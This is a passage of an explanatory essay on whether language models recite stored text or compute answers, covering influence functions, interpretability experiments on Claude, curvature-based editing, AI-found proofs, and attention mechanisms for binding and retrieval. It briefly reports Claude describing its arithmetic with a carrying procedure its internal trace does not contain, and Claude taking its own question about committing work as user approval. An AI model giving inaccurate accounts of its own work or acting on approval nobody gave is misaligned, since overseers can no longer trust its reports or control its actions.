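Here $L(z)$ is the model's prediction error on the document, and $-\nabla L(z)$ is the direction in which training on it pushes the weights. The table $H$ describes how strongly the rest of the training data resists a push in each direction, and $\nabla f$ describes how the log-probability of the answer changes with the weights. A positive result means the document makes the answer more likely.

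For a large model, $H$ is too big to compute exactly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation that worked for models with up to 52 billion weights. In larger models, the connection between an output and the documents that influenced it was more abstract. But a document's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order, which is consistent with the reversal curse.

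*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and Bae, 2024) compares the training documents that influence answers to factual questions with those that influence answers to simple mathematical problems. The study used two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and a sample of 2.5 billion training tokens. Each factual question depended on a mostly different set of documents, which often contained the answer. Mathematical problems of the same type tended to depend on the same documents, which often demonstrated a method with formulas or code. A document that helps with many different problems can't be supplying the answer to each of them. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models' approach to reasoning is unlike retrieval.

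This evidence is weaker than the text searches because the estimates may be wrong. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests. One reason was the approximation of $H$. A more basic reason was that changing a model's weights does not necessarily change its behavior to match. The contrast between facts and methods is plausible, but direct evidence that models compute answers must come from studies of their internal circuits.

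### Copying or learning?

In The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), the journalist Alex Reisner used the book results to argue that models store information and access it rather than learning as people do. He calls a language model essentially "a huge database of contexts" and the tokens most likely to follow them, and recommends "lossy compression" as the more accurate term. He also quotes companies that had denied storing copies, including Google, which had told the US Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data.

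In *The Fallacy of Compression*, the legal scholar Matthew Sag argues that describing models as compression is technically accurate but thoroughly misleading. An MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of detail from every song, and listeners hardly notice, whereas a model keeps a few texts almost whole and most others hardly at all, and nobody can predict exactly which. Sag therefore holds that evidence that a model has memorized one book proves nothing about whether it has memorized another.

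The measurements support Reisner against the companies' blanket denials, since Llama 3.1 70B could not write out *Harry Potter* without storing its wording in some form. They support Sag on how widely this applies. The database description also doesn't fit most of what models write. Since 93% of Pythia's ten-token runs never occurred in its training data, a database of contexts that long would usually have had no matching entry. Shorter contexts would have entries, but a program that used only the last few words could not keep a paragraph on its subject.

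Copying can go beyond exact words, though. The Atlantic's article compares the "pale shape moving through the trees" that Jon glimpses in *A Game of Thrones* with GPT-4.1's "a pale shape, slipping between the trunks". An n-gram search would find little overlap between the two, and nobody has a good baseline for how often human writers come that close to one another.

Mark Lemley, a law professor who has represented Meta and Stability AI and co-wrote the 2025 book study, told The Atlantic that he was unsure whether a model contains a copy of a book or instructions for making one on request. The technical difference is small, because a compressed file is also a set of instructions for rebuilding the original, but it may matter a great deal legally, and courts have split. Ahmed and colleagues reported in January 2026 that a German court had held that memorized text in a model's weights can itself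 be an infringing copy, while two US decisions had found that training can be fair use, with limitations. The German ruling was under appeal at the time.

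## What do models do that joining stored text cannot explain?

A model's output could match nothing in the training data and still be a stored answer in new words. Searching the training text can't rule this out, and influence estimates are only weak evidence that models learn methods as well as facts. Researchers can get better evidence by looking inside the model for the steps between a question and its answer.

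A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas could have "Austin" stored as the answer to the whole question. Or it could work out the state first and then look up that state's capital, in which case its hidden vectors should represent Texas along the way. If someone replaced that representation with one for another state while the model was running, a model that works in two steps would give the new state's capital. A stored answer might survive the change or break down, but we wouldn't expect it to become the new state's capital.

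Storing every answer also wastes memory. To answer 20 questions about the state containing each of 1,000 cities, a model would need 20,000 stored answers. If it first finds the city's state and then recalls the fact about that state, it needs only 1,000 links from cities to states and 20 facts about each of 50 states, or 2,000 items in all. Learning these two steps is therefore useful when a model's memory is limited.

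### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues ran this experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same feature-tracing method that revealed its signals for familiar names. In the Dallas prompt, the features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas features and the capital features both raised the score of "Austin".

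The researchers then tested this account on the original model:

1. They suppressed the Dallas features. The Texas features weakened, those promoting capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals.
2. They suppressed the features for "capital". This time the Texas features hardly changed, while those promoting capitals weakened.
3. They ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California.
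4. They went back to the Dallas prompt, turned the Texas features off and the California features on, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Training text probably never gave Sacramento as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The links from a city to its state and from a state to its capital may well be stored associations, like those in the earlier experiments on recall. But the model used the result of the first lookup as the input to the second, which is different from placing two pieces of text side by side. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside the two steps, so a memorized answer may have contributed to "Austin".

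The pieces need not be tied to particular wording either. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same features in all three languages. They then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in the language of each original prompt. They had to turn the new features up to six times their normal strength, so the experiment is better evidence that these features can change the answer than of how much they normally affect it.

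### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that a model improvises rhyming couplets, since it writes one token at a time. It would write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme when it reached the end.

Researchers gave a model a first line ending in "grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the sound of "grab it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

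The planned word also affected the rest of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a transition that led to "habit" instead. Changing the same features at any token other than the line break had no effect on the last word. In 25 other poems, the researchers turned on features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with that word in 70% of cases. In a poem about moonlight, turning on "green" changed the next line from one about the "peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

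The model could have memorized which words rhyme, and "grab it" and "rabbit" is a familiar rhyme. Choosing a line's last word first and writing toward it is harder to explain as a series of likely next words. But the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the researchers may have missed the plan because the features they used didn't capture it.

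### Adding 36 and 59

The trace for 36 + 59 showed two parallel paths rather than a lookup in a table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One path estimated the answer at around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. Together they gave the correct answer, 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The path for last digits contains a lookup table of single-digit sums, but the model also uses it in texts that contain no written sum. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded, so its year ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced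 this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A model can therefore calculate the correct year for a reference it has never stored.

When asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as schoolbooks teach. The trace contained no such procedure. The model had probably learned this explanation from the many similar ones in its training text, so the lossy-database picture fits the explanation better than it fits the sum.

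The three experiments show that a model can compute answers in steps, but not how often it does. The method works well for only about a quarter of prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because it had worked on them. Even when it works, it reveals a small fraction of what the model does, and it takes the attention weights as given. On the other prompts, the model could rely more on memorized answers, or on computations that this method can't show.

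### Removing what the model recites

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) looks for differences across whole categories of task. It uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights change slightly in a given direction.

When a model has memorized a passage, small changes to its weights in certain directions ruin the recitation, so the loss for that passage has high curvature in those directions. Different passages depend on different directions. If 1,000 memorized passages each have a curvature of 100 in a direction of their own and a curvature of 1 in a direction they all share, the average curvature over all the passages is 0.1 in each private direction and 1 in the shared one. Memorization therefore shows up in directions with low average curvature.

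To find these directions, Merullo and colleagues wrote each weight table as a sum of simple tables,

$$W=\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top ,$$

which have the same form as the key-value pairs in Kohonen's associative memory. For each one, they estimated the average curvature as $\lambda_i\mu_j$. Here $\mu_j$ measures how strongly ordinary text activates the input direction $v_j$, and $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the output direction $u_i$. They removed the flattest components from the feed-forward tables in three layers of OLMo 2 7B and compared the edited model with the original:

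| Type of task | Share of original accuracy kept, in percent |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16 |

The researchers had tuned the edit to stop recitation, so the result in the last row was expected. In the other rows, the edited model kept nearly all its accuracy on logical tasks, including one in an invented language similar to pig Latin, whose rules were in the prompt. It also answered questions from a source text almost as well as before, but had much more trouble when it had to recall the facts itself. If a model did everything by joining memorized fragments, an edit that almost stopped recitation should have badly damaged reasoning too.

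Editing the model reduced its accuracy most on rare facts. Its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original, while its accuracy on countries' largest cities changed by only a few points. Arithmetic was also surprisingly easy to disrupt. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, ending with 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

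Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorized individual sums or needed narrow, specialized directions to calculate precisely. The digit table in Claude would also be hard to classify, because it holds memorized results used in a calculation. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Even so, the results suggest that reciting and reasoning depend on partly different components of the weights, and that recalling facts and doing arithmetic fall somewhere in between.

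### Results that no text contained

Tests on familiar questions can't fully rule out that the answers were in the training text. New mathematical proofs remove most of that doubt, because a proof that nobody had written before can't be in the training data.

The clearest case concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. The task is to decide whether $n$ yes-or-no variables can be set so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition offers three alternatives and at least one must be true. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that for some constant $c>0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. Researchers used it to derive limits on many other problems.

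In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof by its AI that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains that the proof gives an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

For large enough $n$, the exponent is smaller than $cn$ for any fixed $c$, which contradicts the hypothesis. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The computer can't check whether the theorem means what people take it to mean. Szeider checked this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean version correctly states a slightly weaker result that still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm is no better than trying every combination on any input that fits in a computer's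 memory, so its importance is theoretical.

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation, also with a Lean proof. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

Neither model could have looked up these proofs. A year earlier, an OpenAI executive had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) reported that the model had only found existing answers on the internet. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis could not have been found this way, because before October 2026 the literature contained many results that assumed the hypothesis and no proof against it. A system that repeated the most common statements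 in its training text would have got this wrong.

However, the models built on existing methods. Anthropic lists 92 references, including work on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that seems to have little to do with yes-or-no variables. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, used an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. In a comment published by OpenAI, the mathematician Noga Alon praised another OpenAI result, on one of Erdős's favorite geometry problems, for its clever use of tools from algebraic number theory.

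In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes an AI proof that goes further beyond its source. Yuen had published a weaker form of the theorem in 2016 and left the stronger one open. The AI's proof starts where that paper stopped, but uses other techniques to get past the limits of the paper's strategy. About a month earlier, Yuen had tried the problem on GPT-5.5, which made little progress.

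### Familiar tasks and narrow rules

Earlier models often failed when a small change made a familiar task unfamiliar. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested models on ordinary tasks and on versions with different rules. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10, but did much worse in base 9, where 36 + 48 is 85 rather than 84. The method is the same in both bases, apart from when to carry. The models still did better than chance on many of the altered tasks, so they must have learned something more general than the familiar answers.

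Later results were mixed. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and GPT models puzzles about letter sequences, such as applying the change from "abcd" to "abce" to another sequence. When the alphabet was shuffled, people still did well, but the models did much worse. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that a version of GPT-4 could solve such puzzles when it could write and run code. They argued that the puzzles had tested its ability to count positions in the alphabet as much as its grasp of the pattern. These models are all old now, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones. The tests still show that a model can have a general method and apply it unreliably in unfamiliar settings.

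*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) traced simple sums in Llama 3 8B and other models to a small set of neurons. Each neuron responded to a simple pattern, such as a number falling within a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fit it. No single neuron could do the sum, but their combined effects explained most of the models' accuracy. This resembles the two paths in Claude, and it means that a model can be accurate on the kinds of numbers it was trained on without having learned a procedure that works for all numbers.

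Some people extend this account to everything a model does. On their view, a model is a huge lookup table whose entries are short procedures instead of sentences. It has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps for each token. They think superficial features of the prompt select a procedure, and that longer reasoning is a series of these procedures linked by the text the model writes. If they are right, models should usually try one familiar strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to design a new one. One proponent reports seeing roughly this when watching models work on problems, but that is an informal impression.

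Working in short steps doesn't by itself limit a model to easy problems. Every computer program consists of very simple operations, and what it can do depends on how it combines them and how many it can run. Claude wrote 14 million tokens while working on 3-SAT, which gave it 14 million passes through its layers, and each pass could use the results of earlier ones. So the shallow-procedures view may be right about how models work, but it doesn't establish which problems they can't solve.

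Training can also replace memorized examples with a rule. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones, then abruptly begins to get new ones right. Measures of the network's internal complexity fall at the same time, as one would expect if it had replaced a list of examples with a shorter rule. Beckmann and Queloz see this as evidence against the idea that models learn only superficial statistics. They also stress that models often run several mechanisms in parallel, including memorized shortcuts, so finding a rule in a model doesn't mean the model always uses it.

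### Does "recombination" still predict anything?

Someone could accept all of this and still hold that models only recombine pieces of what they have learned. Whether that is a substantial claim depends on what counts as a piece.

If the pieces are stretches of training text, the claim that models only recombine stored pieces is testable, and it fails for most outputs. If they are facts, the claim predicts that a model can answer a new question by chaining stored facts, as in the Dallas experiment, and that it will fail if one of those facts is missing. But if the pieces can be procedures, and the model may combine them in any way and any number of times, it is hard to think of an output that would contradict the claim. A Lean proof, for example, is by definition a combination of existing rules, whether a model or a person wrote it, so in this sense mathematicians also only recombine.

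To make the claim testable again, its supporters would have to say in advance what a model can't produce from the pieces it has. Fortnow (2026) comes close in *Another Step Towards Optiland*. Fortnow believes that P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. An AI solution would count against this, although people might disagree about whether its techniques were new. There is also reason to be cautious about the prediction, because in 2022 Fortnow thought AI was far from being able to fill in the details of a research paper's proofs, and has now given up predicting what it will prove next.

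The problems that AI fails to solve could also be informative. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI's models solved 372 major open problems in one release, less than 10% of those they were given. If models can only recombine known techniques, the solved problems should mostly be ones that known techniques were enough for, but nobody knows what the unsolved ones require.

A controlled experiment would avoid this difficulty. Developers could remove every trace of one well-understood technique from a model's training text, then give the model problems known to need that technique. If the model reinvented it, the stronger claim about recombination would be false. If the model kept failing but solved equally hard problems using techniques it had seen, that would be evidence for the claim.

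## How does a model find things in its prompt and confuse them?

Sometimes an answer needs facts that appear only in the prompt, like Ben's home in the example about Ana and Ben. The model has to use attention to find these facts among the earlier tokens, and some attention heads specialize in this.

### Heads that find and copy

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described the simplest kind. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose the invented name "Zorb Quill" appears early in a prompt, each word is one token, and the model has just written "Zorb" again. Two heads then work together:

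1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector at "Quill" now includes the information that "Zorb" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the query from the new "Zorb" matches tokens that follow a "Zorb". The induction head therefore attends to "Quill" and raises its logit.

This works even on random sequences of tokens, so the heads can't be relying on a stored table of which words tend to follow which. When Olsson and colleagues switched off induction heads in small models, the models became much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later repeated the test on artificial sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no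 better than chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

Answering a question about a long document takes a more flexible kind of copying, because the question rarely repeats the words just before the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads responsible in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. One hidden sentence said that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. They counted a token as copied by a head if, as the model wrote that token, the head attended most strongly to it in the hidden sentence. Only about 3 to 6% of heads copied more than a tenth of the tokens.

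With all these retrieval heads switched off, the model still wrote fluently but recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. With only some of them off, it mentioned the sandwich but not the park. Switching off the heads hardly affected Mistral 7B on exam questions it answered directly from its weights, which supports treating lookup in the context and recall from the weights as separate processes. Performance did suffer when the model wrote out its reasoning first, because it then had to keep referring back to the question.

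Sometimes an unaltered model copied irrelevant text from the document. In those cases, the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong place.

### Keeping pairs together

After reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model can easily find both foods. To answer "Who loves pie?", it also has to keep track of which person goes with which food, which researchers call binding.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with prompts that placed, for example, Alice in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's. They proposed that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to the vectors of both members of a pair. For person $e$ and country $a$ in pair number $k$, the vectors are roughly

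$$f_E(e)+b_E(k)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_A(a)+b_A(k).$$

The $f$ terms represent the person and the country, and the $b$ terms are the tags. To find where Bob lives, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

To test this, the researchers swapped the tags on the two countries in LLaMA 30B and changed nothing else. The share of answers that agreed with the prompt fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the people's tags as well cancelled the effect, while adding random vectors of the same size did nothing. When they made the two tags nearly identical in a smaller LLaMA model, accuracy dropped to about 50%, because the model could no longer match each person to a country, although both countries were still in the prompt.

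### Three ways to find the right pair

These experiments mostly used two or three pairs, and researchers generally took the tag to be something like a place in a list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three mechanisms:

- The positional mechanism works out that the question concerns, say, the second group, and takes the answer from there.
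- The lexical mechanism looks for the word in the question. Asked what Ann loves, it finds the group that contains "Ann".
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer itself.

The reflexive mechanism makes sense because attention only carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Ann loves pie", the vector at "Ann" can't include anything about pie, which comes later, so the model can't answer "Who loves pie?" by searching for a name whose vector mentions pie. Instead, the model creates a pointer to "Ann" at that token, and attention copies the pointer into the vector at "pie". To answer the question, the model retrieves the pointer from "pie" and follows it back to "Ann". This may be how models can use a fact in the prompt in either direction, even though the reversal curse affects facts in the weights.

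In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a model on two prompts. Each listed four people and what they love, in the order shown here, and ended with a question:

- *Original:* Ann: ale; Joe: jam; Pete: pie; Tim: tea. What does Tim love?
- *Altered:* Joe: ale; Ann: pie; Pete: jam; Tim: tea. What does Ann love?

They took the hidden vector at the last token of the altered prompt, from the layer just before the model retrieves its answer, and put it in the same place in the run on the original prompt. Each mechanism predicts a different result:

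| What the transplanted vector contains | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|
| Positional: "second group" | jam |
| Lexical: "the group with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive: "the token *pie*" | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | tea |

They tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion weights, on two kinds of prompt, and tested two of those models on all ten kinds. With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last group, but accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle of the list. The lexical mechanism contributed most when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism when it came first. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the one indicated by the positional mechanism. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeated the positional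 test on Gemma 2 2B and found that the mechanism was reliable at the ends of the list but much weaker in the middle.

The 20% comes from tests in which the experimenters made the mechanisms disagree, so it is not a success rate. When they made two of the mechanisms agree, the model consistently gave the right answer. Because the disagreement was deliberate, mistakes in ordinary use may not fall on neighboring groups as often as they did here.

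Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in one formula for the score of the answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\!\left(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\right)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve, so it also raises the scores of neighboring groups. Its width $\sigma$ is greatest around the middle of the list. The other two terms affect one group each. After a softmax, the formula's probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to those of Gemma 2 2B, where 1 would be a perfect match. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from giving all 20 answers equal probability.

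### How Joe ends up with Pete's pie

Return to the original prompt, but ask what Joe loves. With four people, a model would rarely get this wrong, so suppose they are in the middle of a longer list and that the other foods have negligible scores. The answer comes last in its group, so the reflexive mechanism matters little. The scores below are made up. The positional signal should peak at "jam", but it is blurred and slightly off target:

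| Answer | Positional score | Probability if the lexical mechanism adds 2.5 to "jam" | Probability if it adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ale (Ann) | 1.8 | 5.6% | 23.2% |
| jam (Joe) | 2.0 | 82.8% | 28.3% |
| pie (Pete) | 2.1 | 7.5% | 31.3% |
| tea (Tim) | 1.5 | 4.1% | 17.2% |

If the lexical signal is strong, an imprecise estimate of position in the list hardly matters. Without that signal, "pie" is the most probable answer, and even greedy decoding gives Joe the food that belongs to Pete. The mix-up comes entirely from the poor position estimate. The prompt pairs everyone correctly, and the weights need not contain anything about Joe or Pete.

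*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many pairs a model can keep apart. The researchers gave open models lists of invented assignments, followed by distracting tokens and a question. They recorded the number of pairs at which accuracy had fallen at least halfway from its single-pair level to chance. This number ranged from 3 to 24, the longest list they could test. The median was 3 for models with pre-2023 training methods and 16 for newer ones. Size alone did not explain the difference, since Pythia 12B reached only 4, while Qwen2.5 3B, a quarter of its size, reached 24.

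A model that gives the wrong answer often still represents the right pairing. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, trained a simple classifier to read the answer from the hidden vector at the end of the question. The prompts contained eight pairs, so a random guess among them would be right 12.5% of the time. For the median model, the classifier was right on 29% of the questions the model got wrong. In a related test, pushing the hidden vector toward the classifier's answer raised the accuracy of all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average. So some mix-ups happen because the model fails to use a pairing it still represents, much as an overshadowed fact can remain in the weights. One of the newer models, Qwen2.5 14B, got 98% of the original questions right and made too few errors to analyze.

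A model can also fail a lookup without mixing up items. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) compared two models that encode position differently. In one, 82 to 94% of errors on a test with easily confused items gave a value that belonged to another item. In the other, about half the errors contained none of the values in the prompt, and the model mostly repeated itself.

### Who said what

In a conversation, a model must also match each statement to its speaker. In *MSU-Bench* (2026), a test of models that listen to several people talking, weaker models often chose "unknown". Stronger models gave a definite answer, and their errors were more often about the speaker. In 67% of its errors on the harder questions, Gemini 3 Flash named the wrong speaker.

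*Inherited Heads* (2026) suggests that audio models use the same mechanism for voices as for written names. When asked to describe what one of six speakers had talked about, three audio models picked the right speaker in 6 to 16% of trials, no better than guessing. When the researchers raised the attention scores of 100 heads, the models described whichever speaker the researchers chose in 91 to 99% of trials. This success rate was 81 to 95% when the researchers selected the heads using a text-only model and a written version of the task, and 12.5 to 45% when they used 100 random heads.

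A chatbot also has to distinguish its own messages from the user's. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects cases in which Claude wrote something and then treated it as an instruction from the user. In one, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and took its own question as approval. Dwyer first blamed the software around the model for labeling messages wrongly. Other people then reported similar behavior from other chatbots, often near the end of a very long conversation, which made it less clear whether the software had mislabeled the messages or the model had confused correctly labeled ones.

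Models can make that kind of mix-up. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put the same text into a conversation as the model's own message, as the user's, or as a system message (the operator's instructions), changing only the label. In 13 of 25 open models, the hidden vectors for the model's own message were distinct from those for the other two versions. Seven of those 13 models could also reliably report which messages were their own, and no model without this separation could.

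Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of the seven models. When they replaced it with the user's version, the models attributed at most 7% of their own messages to themselves. The reverse edit made all six more likely to attribute a user's message to themselves, by widely varying amounts. The edited models could still report the last number in a message at least 93% of the time, so the edits disrupted their ability to identify a message's source but not its content.

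*Mine or Yours?* (2026) connected a model directly to another model's internal memory, which overlapped with the first model's memory of its own context. When both memories were weighted equally, Qwen and Llama models presented the other model's assignment as their own in about 49% of answers, compared with none when the models were not connected.

### Is this a database index?

Lookup in the context works much more like a database index than recall from the weights does. The lexical mechanism searches for a matching key, the reflexive one follows a pointer, and retrieval heads can copy the result word for word. The positional mechanism resembles lookup by row number, but unlike a database, it can confuse neighboring rows.

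However, the model doesn't seem to keep a separate record for each item. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gave two objects different colors and tried to read one object's color from that object's hidden vector. The vector revealed the other object's color almost as well, and the small difference disappeared after about 16 filler sentences. Larger models could still answer questions about the colors, and the study concludes that a model goes back to the original statement when it needs the color.

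Models also handle updates differently from a database, which would change both records if a text said that two boxes had swapped contents. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama models leave the original pairings in place and use the swap information to redirect the search when answering a question.

When Gur-Arieh and colleagues transplanted a pointer to a word that did not occur in the original prompt, the model relied on its imprecise estimate of position and gave an answer from nearby in the list. A database can return an empty result when it finds no match.

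## Do longer contexts cause more mix-ups?

When a model gives Pete's pie to Joe, it confuses neighbors in a list. Claim (c) is the broader claim that a longer context makes such errors more likely in general. There is good reason to expect this, because attention weights always add up to 1, so every token in the context, even one irrelevant to the question, takes some attention away from the others.

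### What extra tokens do to attention

Suppose the token with the right answer has an attention score of 10, and each of $N$ other tokens has a score of 0. The right token's attention weight is then

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+N},\qquad e^{10}\approx 22{,}026 .$$

If the right token scores 10 and all the others score 0, softmax attention gives the right token 96% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. Adding one token from a rival statement that also scores 10 reduces that weight as much as adding about 22,000 neutral tokens. Among 1,000 neutral tokens, it cuts the right token's weight from 96% to 49%.

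Rivals and neutral tokens also affect the answer differently. Attention returns a weighted average of the tokens' values, and a million unrelated values may largely cancel out. If they pointed in random directions, their average would be about a thousandth as long as a single value. The right value, even with a weight of 2%, would be about 20 times as strong as this noise. But a rival with 49% of the weight adds one particular wrong value, which doesn't cancel out. So rivals should cause mix-ups at lengths where neutral text does little harm, unless the values in neutral text have something in common and don't cancel out.

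No softmax head can avoid dilution forever. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved this for any head whose scores stay between a minimum $m$ and a maximum $M$. With $n$ tokens in the context and $\delta=M-m$, every attention weight $a_k$ satisfies

$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n}\;\le\; a_k\;\le\;\frac{e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

The upper bound follows because the top of the softmax fraction is at most $e^M$, and the bottom is a sum of $n$ terms that are each at least $e^m$. This argument requires a limit on the scores, and the researchers also proved that a transformer with a finite vocabulary always has one.

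How soon dilution matters depends on $\delta$. When Veličković and colleagues gave two Gemma models about 4,000 tokens of code, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged just under 6 in both, so the 10 in the example is high for a typical head. But the widest gap was 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger one. A token that scored 14.8 above a million others would keep over 70% of the attention. With a gap of 32.7, the upper bound stays above 100%, and is therefore uninformative, until the context exceeds 150 trillion tokens.

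To keep half the attention, the right token has to score $\ln N$ higher than each of the $N$ other tokens. This gap is 6.9 for 1,000 other tokens and only doubles, to 13.8, for a million.

Some remedies widen the gap as the context grows. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, tested one that multiplies every score by $s\ln N$, where $s$ is a constant. A gap of $\Delta$ becomes $s\Delta\ln N$, so the right token's weight is

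$$\frac{N^{s\Delta}}{N^{s\Delta}+N}=\frac{1}{1+N^{\,1-s\Delta}} ,$$

which never drops below one half if $s\Delta$ is at least 1. Veličković and colleagues instead proposed lowering the softmax temperature when attention spreads out. They advised against a temperature of zero, which would give all the attention to the highest score, because in a long context the highest score may belong to the wrong token.

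Another remedy is to replace the softmax. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) used a function that gives every score below a threshold a weight of exactly zero, so adding any number of low-scoring tokens to the context takes no attention from the others. A model they trained on sequences of 64 tokens still scored 95.3% on a lookup task with 65,000 tokens.

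These methods deal with dilution, but they can't separate the correct item from a competing one with the same score. Multiplying both scores by the same number leaves them equal, and a threshold either keeps both or removes both.

### Length or competition?

A longer prompt usually also contains more text that resembles the evidence. Two studies tried to separate the effects of length and content, and their titles suggest opposite conclusions.

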